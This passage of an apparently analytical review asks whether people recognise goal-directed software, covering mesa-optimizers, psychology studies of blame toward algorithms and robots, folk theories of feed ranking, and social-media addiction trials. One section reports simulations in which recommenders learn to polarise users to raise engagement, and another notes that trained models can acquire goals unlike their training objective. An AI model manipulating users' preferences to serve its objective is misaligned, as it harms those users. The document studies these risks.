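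The procedure is reliable only within limits that people set. With a step size of 1.1, it overshoots from 0 to 6.6 and then to −1.32, getting farther from 3 each time. If a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, w would move away from 3 and the program would keep going. Like the thermostat that Kenton and colleagues discuss, gradient descent depends on its designers to notice when its actions have the opposite effect.

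Gradient descent also differs from natural selection in that it changes one network, calculating each change to reduce the error, rather than selecting from a population of networks. This weakens the analogy. Shtulman's transformationists wrongly believed something fairly similar about moths, so they might describe gradient descent quite well as long as they didn't add that the network changes because it needs to.

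Reinforcement learning is more like selection. The system tries various actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Transformationists might overlook the failed attempts, just as they overlook the birds that starved.

None of these studies of evolution included questions about machine training, so they don't show that people who misunderstand one also misunderstand the other. Researchers could easily adapt Shtulman's basketball question to machine training. Participants could watch a program improve at a game through training that favoured its successful random moves, then choose among the same four kinds of explanation.

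### What training leaves behind

A sceptic can accept that training steers towards an outcome and still deny that the finished product has a goal. For example, a hypothetical program starts by recommending two videos, A and B, equally often. Each time it recommends A, it receives a reward, and training makes A slightly more likely. After many rounds it recommends A almost every time. If the engineers then switch off the learning and reward B instead, the program keeps recommending A. Training left it with only a tendency to choose A, and it was never pursuing the reward.

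The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that this gives no reason to assume the trained system will seek reward. The training objective can therefore differ from the goals of the trained system, if it has any. Similarly, evolution gave ants instincts that sustain complex societies, but no ant has to understand what those instincts achieve.

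In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of "optimizer" than the one used so far. They count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Training may produce such an optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. Training may instead produce a large collection of habits with no internal search. The program that recommends A is only a habit, and a viewer who sees no goal in it is right.

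The definition is hard to apply because nobody can say with confidence what is "explicitly represented" even in a human brain. A test based on behaviour avoids this problem, but its answer depends on what counts as the system. Suppose the engineers switch the learning back on. As long as the program still sometimes selects B, rewards for B will gradually shift its choices. The program together with its training then tracks the reward, although the program alone does not. Similarly, if a company keeps retraining its recommender on what viewers did the day before, a viewer who sees the recommender as only a fixed set of habits overlooks an optimizer that includes the retraining.

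Trained systems can also behave in a goal-directed way without further training, as a maze-solving language model did in a 2026 study by Arghal and colleagues. The model tended to collect keys it didn't need, which fits Turner's point that training can instil something other than the task at hand. The study is evidence against the claim that trained models have no goals in the behavioural sense, but neither it nor the 2025 tests by Everitt and colleagues examined whether a model pursues its training objective.

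Human history suggests that a process without goals can produce beings with very ambitious goals. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants in a fairly limited environment, yet some people now devote their lives to projects meant to matter centuries from now. A sceptic can answer that a system will learn to plan this far ahead only if doing so improves its results during training, and that a system trained only to answer questions may never learn it. This answer is weaker for systems that companies train to carry out long tasks, because planning ahead helps with those.

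People's answers are harder to score because a network's goal may differ from its training objective. A viewer who says that her feed wants more watch time may be right about the objective but wrong about the network. Assuming that a network acquires whatever goal its makers set is much like assuming that a woodpecker chick grows whatever beak its species needs.

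## Experiments on blame and intent: software, robots and people

When software harms somebody, people may ask whether the harm had a purpose and, if so, whose. Psychologists study such judgements with short written stories called vignettes. To compare reactions to people and machines, they describe the same harm to two groups of readers and change only who or what caused it.

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, wrote a story about AeonTech, an invented technology company that hires almost no women as software engineers. An audit traces this to the first stage of hiring, where each application gets one to five stars and women systematically get fewer than men. Some participants read that a human resources specialist awarded the stars, and the others read that a self-learning algorithm called SigmaEvalu8 did.

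Each participant read a randomly chosen version, so a clear difference between the groups' answers must come from the change of actor. But changing the actor can also change what else readers assume. A reader may imagine the specialist judging a few hundred applications and the algorithm judging many thousands, although the story gives no numbers.

### Four judgements about one harm

Readers can judge a harm in several ways, and researchers do not always ask about the same one.

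| Judgement | What a reader of the AeonTech story decides |
|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | whether the star ratings kept women out |
| Intent | whether the rater meant to keep women out |
| Blame | how much reproach the rater or the company deserves |
| Outrage | how angry the discrimination makes her |

A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash, but he doesn't intend it and may not deserve blame. Researchers can separate intent from outcome by describing someone who knowingly does something dangerous and varying whether anyone gets hurt.

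Of the four, intent is the closest to attributing a goal, but it is a poor match because it suggests a mind and because a system's goal may differ from the harm it causes.

### Less outrage at an algorithm

In the main comparison, 770 American participants rated their agreement with statements on scales from 0 to 100.

| Average rating | Human specialist | Algorithm | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination | 73.40 | 61.10 | 0.42 |
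| Prejudiced motive | 74.67 | 59.36 | 0.58 |
| Intention not to hire women | 74.77 | 54.13 | 0.69 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If the answers followed a bell curve, a d of 0.42 would mean that a randomly chosen reader of the human version was more outraged than a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version about 62% of the time.

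Bigman and colleagues first tested 240 people and found no significant difference in outrage (p = 0.098). They then registered a plan to raise the total to 800. The final difference is too large to be plausibly explained by the added participants. Five further studies also found less outrage at an algorithm, with d between 0.26 and 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample by far, 1,503 people in the UK, so the true effect is probably near the lower end of that range.

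Readers may have been right to give a lower rating for intent, in which case it isn't under-detection. Bigman and colleagues based the story on an Amazon algorithm for screening applications, which marked down those that mentioned women's colleges or phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The objective of such a system is presumably to pick out promising applicants, and excluding women is a side effect. A reader can deny that SigmaEvalu8 meant to exclude women and still see that it was selecting for something.

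The algorithm's average score for intent was 54, just above the middle of the scale, and the standard deviation of 34 suggests that readers disagreed widely. Some may have thought the software really disliked women, while others may have agreed that it was "sexist" because its ratings had a sexist effect.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported the opposite result for motive. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. This was a conference poster, which deserves less weight than a full paper, but Bigman worked on both projects. It is unclear whether people generally see less prejudice in algorithms, because researchers don't yet know what reverses the result.

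Ignorance about software doesn't seem to explain the gap in outrage. Bigman and colleagues gave a similar story to 155 technology workers at five Norwegian companies, who were also less outraged by the algorithm than by a human (6.16 against 6.60 on a seven-point scale). The gap was largest among those who said they knew the most about AI and absent among those who said they knew the least. People who know more about AI may be more confident that an algorithm has no feelings about women.

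### A runaway train in a mine

Vignettes can also compare machines with different bodies. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reports experiments about a train without brakes that is about to kill four miners. A repairman, a robot or an "Artificial Intelligence" can switch the train to a side track, where it will kill one miner instead. Drawings showed the robot as either mechanical or humanoid, with the same text for both. The AI was a stationary machine that detected the train through surveillance cameras.

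Participants used a slider to rate how much blame the actor deserved for its decision. The table shows the average ratings for the repairman and a robot. In the third experiment, acting meant dropping a cart onto the track to slow the train, which killed the single miner.

| Experiment | Actor | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with drawings | human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
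| First, with drawings | mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, text only | human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| Third, text only | robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with drawings | human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, with drawings | mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

In both experiments, people blamed the human much more for acting than for standing by, but they did not do this with the robot. In the first experiment, this difference between human and robot appeared only when the text was neutral, not when it emphasised the miner who would die.

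The second experiment, with 941 participants, did not replicate the result. People blamed both the human and the mechanical robot more for acting than for not acting, by 18.1 and 13.4 points respectively. The third experiment gives the result only moderate support. Malle and Scheutz report a p-value of 0.031 for the text-only comparison, which fits a one-sided test. The usual two-sided value would be about 0.06, and the comparison with drawings gave 0.08.

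Malle and Scheutz concluded that people treat a humanoid robot much like a human but treat a mechanical robot differently. However, they found no significant difference when they compared the two robots directly in the first experiment (p = 0.11).

People blamed the AI more for acting than for not acting, as they did the repairman. If a less human body made people less inclined to treat a machine like a person, they should have judged the AI least like the repairman. Malle and Scheutz suspect that most people have no clear picture of an "AI", so they judge it by what would be right or wrong in general.

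Many participants refused to blame a machine at all (35.5% in the first experiment, 32.5% in the second and 23% in the third). In the third, people who saw drawings refused to blame the AI more often (45%) than the robots (26%). This is the only sign in these experiments that the lack of a robot body matters, and there was no such difference in the first two.

Such refusals make average blame hard to interpret, because many of these participants set the slider to zero. If, for example, 35% of participants gave a robot no blame and the rest gave it 40 points, the average would be 26, which could look like mild blame even though nobody chose a number near it.

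Refusing to blame the machine is not evidence that a participant overlooked its goal. The story tells every participant that the machine "decides" whether to switch the train, and a participant can accept this but still think that blaming a machine makes no sense. In earlier studies of the dilemma, 25–35% of participants either denied that the robot had moral capacities or held its programmers responsible. That figure does not separate the two groups.

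### Judging machines by results

Hidalgo and colleagues drew a broader conclusion from more than 80 randomised experiments, described in their book *How Humans Judge Machines*. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports their finding that people judge machines mostly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If so, people should be harder on a human when harm looks deliberate and harder on a machine when the harm looks accidental, because good intentions excuse only the human.

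This pattern fits the AeonTech results fairly well and also fits the idea that people expect a robot to sacrifice one miner to save four. But people do not judge robots only by how many lives they save. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, people judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who were to blame for the accident.

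People can judge a machine by its results without asking what goal it was pursuing. A mother could be very angry that a recommender system disrupted her son's sleep and never consider whether it was steering him. Strong reactions to harm are therefore poor evidence that people recognise when software is goal-directed.

### Explaining what a robot did

A more recent experiment varied a robot's body and asked about explanations instead of blame. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots: a machine with a gripper arm, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which looks much like a woman. Each participant read about ten chores the robot had done and wrote the explanation they would expect from it.

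Kopecka and Such counted an explanation as "anthropomorphic" if it implied a mental capacity such as wanting, knowing or perceiving. The share of anthropomorphic explanations was 64% for the machine with the gripper, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation between anthropomorphic explanations and human-like appearance was small (ρ = 0.176, p = 0.018), and they did not correct for the many comparisons they made.

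Some of these explanations don't necessarily attribute a mind to the machine. Kopecka and Such counted "To keep the plant healthy" as a desire, but it is also an ordinary way to state an action's purpose. Even so, people readily gave purposes for what an unhumanlike machine did. Only four of the 1,800 answers mentioned feelings.

Participants were about equally likely to mention the robot's programming regardless of its appearance. If people credited the makers mainly because a machine lacked human features, they should have mentioned programming more often for the gripper robot. But all three robots had bodies, and the question "Why did the robot do it?" prompted participants to look for a reason. The experiment does not show what people would write about a program with no body, such as one that reorders a shopping list overnight.

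### "Algorithm", "computer program" or "AI"

People often have only a name and a description to go on when they imagine software without a body. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, asked 397 people to each rate one of ten terms. Participants attributed more human characteristics, such as having intentions, to "artificial intelligence" than to most of the other terms, especially "computer" and "computer program".

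People pictured a clearer shape for "computer" than for "artificial intelligence", yet they thought the computer less human. So a term that suggests no particular body can still prompt people to think of intentions. The choice of term accounted for only 14% of the variation in how human the systems seemed.

In a second study, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. Either a manager or a system assigned him to check a machine part or evaluated him from recordings of his calls. The stories came from an earlier experiment by Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an "algorithm" for assigning work. Langer and colleagues obtained the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot". But people trusted the system significantly less than the manager when it was called "artificial intelligence", an "automated system", a "sophisticated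 statistical model" or, in Lee's own word, an "algorithm".

Bigman and colleagues called SigmaEvalu8 a "self-learning AI system". Readers might have seen less intent in the same ratings if the story had called it a computer program. Researchers comparing attitudes across studies or years therefore need to check that the questions used the same words.

Grammar may also affect how people assign responsibility. "Scan AI saved many lives" makes the software the agent, while "Doctors saved many lives by using Scan AI" makes it an instrument. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) used these two framings to write two versions of a story in which a chatbot called Dr. A.I. gives dangerous health advice and many patients end up in hospital.

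Their 122 participants, mostly first- and second-year students, rated each party's responsibility separately on a scale up to 100, so they could rate the AI higher without rating the company lower. The averages were 70 for the company, 49 for the AI and 43 for the patients. The most common ratings for the AI were 0, 50 and 100, so here too the average doesn't reflect how much participants disagreed.

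The wording did not change the average ratings. Petersen and Almor then used ordinal models, which use only the order of the ratings. In these models, participants with little experience of AI held it more responsible when the wording made it the agent (p = 0.032), but more experienced participants did not. Participants also held the company somewhat less responsible when the AI was the agent (p = 0.036), and this effect was stronger among more experienced participants.

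These findings are only suggestive. Half of the participants rated their experience of AI at 10 or less out of 100, so many of the "more experienced" students may have had little. With a sample this small and p-values this close to 0.05, another group of students could easily give a different result. Calling the AI responsible also doesn't show that a participant thought it had a goal, since people hold faulty brakes responsible for a crash too.

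### Is it a mistake to credit the makers?

Petersen and Almor's participants held the company most responsible, but other results are mixed on whether using an algorithm protects a company. Bigman and colleagues asked 458 people how outraged they were at the company, AeonTech, first after reading how it screened applications and again after learning of the discrimination.

| Who screened applications | Outrage before | Outrage after | Increase |
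|---|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 11.42 | 60.15 | 48.73 |
| Algorithm | 23.58 | 64.50 | 40.92 |

Outrage at AeonTech rose less when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human specialist had, but only because people already disliked the company for using an algorithm. After the discrimination, outrage was no lower with the algorithm than with the specialist. That earlier dislike fits nine studies by Bigman and Gray in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*.

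When other participants compared two discriminating companies, they judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly than the other (54.44 against 59.74). In another of the studies, people were less likely to find a company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated. Participants also linked the harm to the people behind the software, and were more outraged when male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had created the algorithm.

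Whether readers are right to do this depends on how the algorithm came to discriminate. Bigman and colleagues describe several possibilities. A programmer may deliberately make it score women lower, in which case the purpose is his, and a reader who attributes the discrimination to him has missed nothing important. An algorithm may also learn to imitate biased human recruiters. Its builders may not have wanted to hire fewer women, though somebody chose which decisions it should copy.

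The most revealing case is an algorithm that penalises women because they tend to leave the company sooner, perhaps because the company is sexist. If managers asked only for employees who would stay, a reader is right to think that this was their objective. But if she thinks they told the algorithm to avoid women, she is wrong about how they pursued it and may expect investigators to find an instruction that nobody wrote.

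The managers may still deserve blame for the working conditions or for failing to check the ratings. Like the employer in Chan and colleagues' comparison, they can be responsible without having chosen the means. Crediting the makers is therefore often correct about who is responsible, even when it doesn't fully explain how the system works.

Even if the algorithm's goal comes from the company, mentioning it can help readers predict what the algorithm will do when one way of reaching that goal becomes unavailable. Mentioning a goal may add nothing for a thermostat, which has only one way to warm a room. But suppose AeonTech removes the applicants' sex from the data. A reader who thinks the company simply told the algorithm to avoid women will expect the discrimination to stop, while one who realises that the algorithm uses whatever predicts a long stay will expect it to use other clues, such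 as the name of a women's college.

A reader who expects the discrimination to stop has overlooked that the algorithm will adapt, even if she rightly blames the company. Most vignette studies do not collect such predictions, so they cannot distinguish her from someone who blames the company and also understands that the algorithm will adapt.

The opposite mistake is to blame only the software. Petersen and Almor note that some companies have already argued they are not legally responsible for what their AIs tell people.

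### Noticing without being told

Readers of the vignettes don't have to notice anything for themselves. In the AeonTech story, an audit has already found the discrimination and traced it to the star ratings. A real applicant might get only a rejection email, without seeing her own stars or anyone else's. Someone who rates SigmaEvalu8's intent at 80 after reading about the audit might never have suspected such intent from the email.

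The studies also lack a comparison with a machine that has no goal, so they cannot measure how often people see intent where there is none. Without this false-alarm rate, researchers cannot tell whether participants gave low ratings for intent because they had poor evidence or because they were cautious.

A different experiment could measure whether people notice a goal. Participants would look through a set of 40 job applications with star ratings and say what, if anything, the rater was selecting for. In half of the sets, the stars would favour people likely to stay for years, using whatever clue each application offered, such as a short commute or a long previous job. In the rest, the stars would be random. The researchers would tell some participants that a person had given the ratings and others that a program had. If people found the pattern less often when they thought a program had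 given the ratings, but reported patterns in the random sets just as often, they would be less sensitive to the same evidence from software. If they reported fewer patterns in both kinds of set, they might only be more reluctant to say that a program had a goal.

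## What users believe about recommendation algorithms

Recommenders that optimize for engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time, repeat four steps. They predict how a user would respond to each available item, combine the predictions for each item into a score, show the items with the highest scores, and adjust their predictions based on what the user does.

In an invented example, a program ranks three items for one viewer. It uses the probability that she will press "like" and the number of minutes it expects her to spend on each item:

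score = 10 × P(like) + w × expected minutes

The company sets w, the weight on watch time.

| Item | P(like) | Expected minutes | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo from a friend | 0.30 | 0.5 | 3.05 | 3.5 |
| Cooking clip | 0.15 | 3 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Episode of a crime series | 0.05 | 9 | 1.4 | 9.5 |

Raising w from 0.1 to 1 reverses the order. People at the company changed this one number, which applies to every user and every item, but nobody there decided to put the friend's photo last.

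Suppose the viewer then watches the episode for 12 minutes instead of 9. If the program moves its prediction a fifth of the way towards the actual time, it will predict 9.6 minutes for the next episode, which will score 10.1. If she never scrolls down to the photo, the program gets no new evidence about it, so a mistaken prediction about an item near the bottom can last a long time.

Companies publish little about the actual weights in their ranking systems, but Twitter, now X, released some of its ranking code in 2023. A predicted like had a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply 13.5, so a predicted reply counted 27 times as much. Crook notes that platforms often keep their measures secret, but he infers from their dependence on advertising that they behave as though they were maximising something close to time spent. He calls "user satisfaction" a euphemism for watch time. The two would differ,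 however, if a platform also asked viewers whether they were glad they had watched.

### Changing what the viewer likes

A recommendation program can increase watch time by finding videos a viewer already likes or by changing what she likes. Suppose she watches 10 minutes of any travel video. She watches only 6 minutes of each of her first three conspiracy videos, but they interest her enough that she watches 14 minutes of each one after that. Over ten recommendations, travel gives 100 minutes and conspiracy gives 3 × 6 + 7 × 14 = 116. A program that maximizes watch time for only the next video will choose travel every time, while one trained to maximize the total may learn to choose conspiracy.

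Evans and Kasirzadeh, whose 2023 paper Crook cites, call this "user tampering". They simulated a recommender of political content that used reinforcement learning. It consistently learned to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations, because it could then predict their clicks more reliably. The simulation shows that this strategy works if people's opinions shift as the researchers assumed, but not that any real platform has learned it. Chan and colleagues cite related work in which even simple predictive programs, depending on how engineers train them, could shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

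A user could hardly notice this from her own feed, because she would see more conspiracy videos and like them, just as she would if the program had correctly guessed her taste.

### Friends who seemed to have gone quiet

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, studied whether people knew that Facebook filtered their feed. They interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to resemble the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. They asked, among other things, whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in the participant's feed. They concluded that 25 of the 40 (62.5%) did not know about the filter.

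These 25 knew they missed some posts but thought it was because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Eslami and colleagues then showed participants all their friends' recent posts next to the ones Facebook had selected. Eleven of the 25 discovered they had been wrong about friends whose posts Facebook had hidden. Seven had assumed those friends never posted. Others had thought a friend was deliberately keeping posts from them because the two weren't close.

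A participant who blamed a missing post on a friend's coolness overlooked the program's selection of posts and attributed to the friend an intention the friend did not have. The missing post seemed to need an explanation, and coolness was a more familiar one than a ranking formula.

Long exposure did not help people find out about the filter, since the two groups did not differ noticeably in how many years they had used Facebook, how many friends they had or what share of their friends' posts they saw. The 15 participants who knew about the filter had usually discovered it by comparison, and 12 of them had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about it, because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. *Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps* (2020) also argues that much of what people know about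 algorithms comes from using them. Eslami and colleagues' results indicate that people also need to see some of what the program did with other posts or other users.

Another 2015 study seems to contradict Eslami's. *The algorithmic imaginary* (Bucher, 2016) reports that Rader and Gray surveyed 464 Facebook users, of whom 75% did not think they saw everything their friends posted and only 8% thought they did. But Eslami's unaware participants also knew that they missed posts. Some of Rader and Gray's 75% may likewise have blamed their own scrolling, so the two results are closer than they look. Rader and Gray did judge, however, that most respondents understood the system fairly well.

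### How many people know now

Later surveys asked about different things, so their results do not form a trend.

| Survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| Pew, United States, January 2019 | 74% did not know that Facebook kept a list of their advertising preferences |
| University of Zurich, Switzerland | 66% felt that they saw content similar to what they had looked at before |
| University of Zurich, Switzerland | 54% had the impression that search results had been sorted specifically for them |

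The Pew figure comes from IAMCR's *Managing Algorithms*, and the Swiss ones from a report by the university's media research department, IKMZ. The same person could easily fit both the American 74% and the Swiss 66%, because she may notice that she keeps seeing ads for shoes online without knowing that Facebook has a page listing "shoes" among her interests.

*Kjennskap til algoritmer* (Gran, Booth and Bucher, 2021) compared Norwegian population surveys from 2016 and 2018 and sorted internet users into six types: unaware, uncertain, affirmative, neutral, sceptical and critical. The last four describe how people feel about algorithms. An affirmative user may like her recommendations because she sees them as a handy filter, or because she thinks something is working hard to please her.

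A more recent master's thesis, *Measuring Algorithmic Literacy and Internet Skills in Hawaiʻi Resident Internet Users* (Parke, 2025), also treats awareness that an algorithm exists and knowledge of how it works as two separate parts of algorithm literacy. This distinction matters when interpreting any survey from the past two years. After so much news about AI and about lawsuits against social media companies, probably far fewer than 62.5% of users would now be surprised to learn that Facebook filters their feed, but users could still be wrong about what the filter optimizes for.

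### What people take the algorithm to be

Researchers call an ordinary user's informal account of how a system works a folk theory. Sorting these theories by who or what has the goal in each one helps answer whether people overlook optimizers. The names in the table are pseudonyms for Bucher's interviewees.

| The algorithm is… | Example | Whose goal is it? |
|---|---|---|
| a neutral filter | A participant in the study by Eslami and colleagues thought that something had to remove posts "you may not be as interested in" | nobody's in particular |
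| a mirror of the user | Lena joked that either the algorithm was bad or she really did want celebrity news and contact with her ex | the user's |
| a company's plan | Anthony, an art professor, suspected "intentional manipulations" by Facebook's management | the company's |
| something that acts for itself | Rachel felt that "the algorithm is trying to make decisions on my behalf" | the algorithm's |

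The categories overlap. Someone may think that the company built a filter that reflects her interests and that the company profits from it.

In *Folk theories of algorithms*, Ytre-Arne analysed open-ended answers from a representative 2019 survey in Norway and identified five theories: algorithms are confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative. Most of these describe an effect on the user. "Exploitative" comes closest to attributing a purpose to the algorithm, but a person who uses the word can mean that the company exploits her. Answers that refer to the people behind the algorithm may be common. According to reframe[Tech], 34% of Europeans associated the use of algorithms with more power for programmers.

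Some users describe the software itself as a sort of person. Siles and colleagues (2020) interviewed Spotify users in Costa Rica and found two main theories. The first was that Spotify is a social being that watches its users to recommend music, and the second was that it is a machine that gives good results if users train it properly. In *A Hypothesis and Four Theses*, de Seta counts their work among studies of folklore "about" algorithms, as opposed to folklore that people create with them.

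Users can suspect that an app is watching or listening without seeing a goal in it. Jessa, one of Bucher's interviewees, was sleeping on an air mattress when Facebook showed her an ad for one, and she wondered how the algorithm could have known. She was asking where it got the information, and a thermostat also needs information about the room. A user can worry about what her phone hears and never ask what the recommender does with that information.

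### Belief or manner of speaking?

Rachel's remark that the algorithm "is trying" to decide things may not mean that she attributes agency to it, since people also say that a stiff drawer doesn't want to open. Bucher quotes another user, Albert, who concluded that algorithms are "just machines" after a well-known failure in which Facebook showed a bereaved father a cheerful review of his year with a picture of his daughter who had died.

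Bucher's interviews cannot show how common either view is. She searched Twitter for posts about Facebook's algorithm, wrote to 47 of the people who posted them and interviewed 25 by email. Her sample would therefore leave out satisfied users who never thought about the algorithm. The people she interviewed had generally noticed it when it seemed to break down, which fits the earlier finding that unpredictable objects make people more inclined to see a mind.

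People may also have picked up the phrase from someone else. Schellewald (2022) argues in *Theorizing stories about algorithms*, an ethnography of TikTok users, that the stories people tell each other about algorithms repeatedly prompt them to make sense of something they cannot see. A teenager who says that TikTok "wants" her to watch football may be repeating a friend's story rather than reporting something she noticed herself.

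People's behavior is better evidence, although it can also be interpreted in more than one way. Michael, a musician in Bucher's study, thought that few people would see a post unless it attracted likes and comments within ten minutes, so he chose his days and words carefully. Lucas deliberately liked friends' posts so that more people would see them. Both adapted their behavior to the program. But Michael could follow his rule, that early likes push a post up, without thinking that the program had a goal.

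Removing Facebook's like button would reveal the difference, as with the earlier test of removing a favourite channel. Only a user who thought the program was trying to hold people's attention would expect it to use another sign of interest, such as how long people looked at a post.

DeVito (2021) argues that social platform users need folk theories that point them in a useful direction, and that earlier research mostly covered how people first form these theories rather than how they keep revising them. Users who expected the algorithm to adapt should have less to revise when a platform changes its ranking.

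### Does failing to see an agent keep people watching?

Crook claims that people overuse video and social media platforms partly because they do not recognise the recommendation algorithm as an agent. Some parts of this claim have much better evidence than others.

It is fairly clear that many people spend more time on these platforms than they would like. Evidence that this damages their health is less direct. Crook cites a review that links problematic internet use among students to poor mental health, but such use involves more than recommenders, and unhappiness may lead students to go online more.

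Crook relies on two studies for the claim that the recommender's agent-like properties lengthen use. Hasan and colleagues (2018) reported that using recommender systems had "a significant positive influence on excessive usage of video websites". Cao and colleagues (2020) linked personalisation on social media to users' attachment and, through it, to addictive behaviour. Crook thinks goal-directedness, flexibility and learning best explain these results. However, people who watch a lot also see more recommendations, so the influence could run partly the other way. A fixed list of popular videos that played one after another might also keep people watching. To isolate the effect of learning, researchers would need to compare such a list with a recommender that adapts to each viewer.

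Recognition is the most doubtful part, and the study by Eslami and colleagues gives some evidence that Crook doesn't discuss. The researchers emailed participants two to six months after showing them what Facebook had hidden, and 30 replied. The paper reports that 83% had changed how they used the site, but it also mentions nine people who had not, which would make the figure 70%.

Twenty-one of the 30 had begun trying to influence what they saw. Many switched to a chronological feed, and some became choosier about what they liked because they now knew their likes had consequences. Only three used Facebook less. One had stopped completely because she felt Facebook had lied to her by hiding posts without saying so. Her reaction was the strongest reported, and she directed it at the company.

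These replies partly support Crook, because many participants became more careful. But they did so to get a better feed, which may well keep them on the site longer. Participants who already knew about the filter when the study began opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for those who did not. Heavy use probably led them to discover the filter, but knowing about it evidently had not brought their use down to the level of the others.

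The evidence is weak either way. Everyone in the study saw the hidden posts, so there was no comparison group, and participants reported their own behaviour. More importantly, Eslami and colleagues showed participants that Facebook was selecting posts, but did not tell them what the selection was meant to achieve.

### Addictive design in court

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in a social media addiction trial found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, who had used YouTube since she was six and Instagram since she was nine. She blamed features including recommendation algorithms and autoplay, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Her lawyers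 had shown jurors internal documents in which Meta executives discussed how to attract children and teenagers.

The companies disputed what caused her problems. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that Meta pointed to her turbulent home life, while YouTube compared itself to television and said she had watched its short videos for an average of one minute a day. Her lawyers had to prove only that negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

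Federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the court told jurors to disregard the content KGM had seen. The companies asked for a new trial, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that she held that the law does not protect design choices and that there was substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design, whatever the content.

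This separation works well for autoplay and endless feeds, which do the same thing to everybody. It works less well for a recommender, because choosing content is all a recommender does. Jurors could consider the company's decision to use one, but could hardly consider which videos it had picked for KGM or whether it had found a sequence that kept her watching. They could find Meta negligent without seeing any goal in the algorithm, so the verdict is evidence of how they judged the companies but little evidence of how they understood the software.

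A second Los Angeles trial might have added to this, but TikTok, YouTube, Meta and finally Snap settled with the two teenage plaintiffs. The terms are confidential, and the plaintiffs had accused the companies of "deliberate design choices" (Bansal, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, 2026). The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026).

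As with AeonTech's hiring algorithm, a remedy has to allow for the software adapting. If a court banned autoplay but left a recommender optimizing for watch time, it would still select whatever kept people watching, such as videos that end on a cliffhanger. A limit on total time is harder to get around because it restricts the outcome itself, so it can work even if nobody knows which videos the recommender would have used to keep someone watching. Meta agreed to change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers when it settled with 52 attorneys general in August 2026, and The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) gives daily screen-time limits as an example of the changes.

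## Surveys of perceived AI agency before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was many people's first experience of an AI system that answered them in full sentences. They may now overlook fewer optimizers if the experience made them more likely to see agency in all kinds of software, but if it changed only how they see chatbots, they may overlook a recommender or a trading program as easily as before.

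### A small rise after 2022

Few researchers asked the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, did so in a survey that began in 2021. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) describes the second wave, in which 1,169 US adults took part in April and May 2023. Only nine of 93 comparisons with 2021 showed a significant change. In one of them, people saw more mind in existing AI, particularly a capacity to think analytically.

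*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which uses one wave of the same survey from 2021 and two from 2023, also reports that perceived mind rose significantly. The rise suggests that people came to think of AI as somewhat more intelligent, but it is weak evidence that they came to see it as more purposeful, because analytical thinking is a sign of intelligence rather than of pursuing a goal.

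The average rating could also have risen without anyone changing their mind about a particular system, because people may have pictured different systems when they heard "AI" in 2023. Suppose people give chatbots 70 for analytical thinking and all other AI 60. The average is 62.5 if a quarter of them picture a chatbot when they hear "AI", and 67.5 if three-quarters do.

There is little sign, however, that attitudes changed most towards systems that converse. Pauketat and colleagues asked how much moral concern people felt for 11 kinds of AI, including factory robots, video game characters and "complex language algorithms". Concern rose significantly for robots that resemble companion animals, but the rise for language algorithms was not significant. Moral concern is not the same as perceived agency, so this evidence is only indirect.

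A third wave dates from November and December 2024. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that 17% of a representative sample of 1,099 US adults believed that sentient AI already existed. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* cites an earlier US survey in which 20% believed this, so the belief does not seem to have spread as chatbots did. The report came out in February 2026, but its data cannot show how people see the AI agents that companies have released since the survey.

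### From search engine to friend

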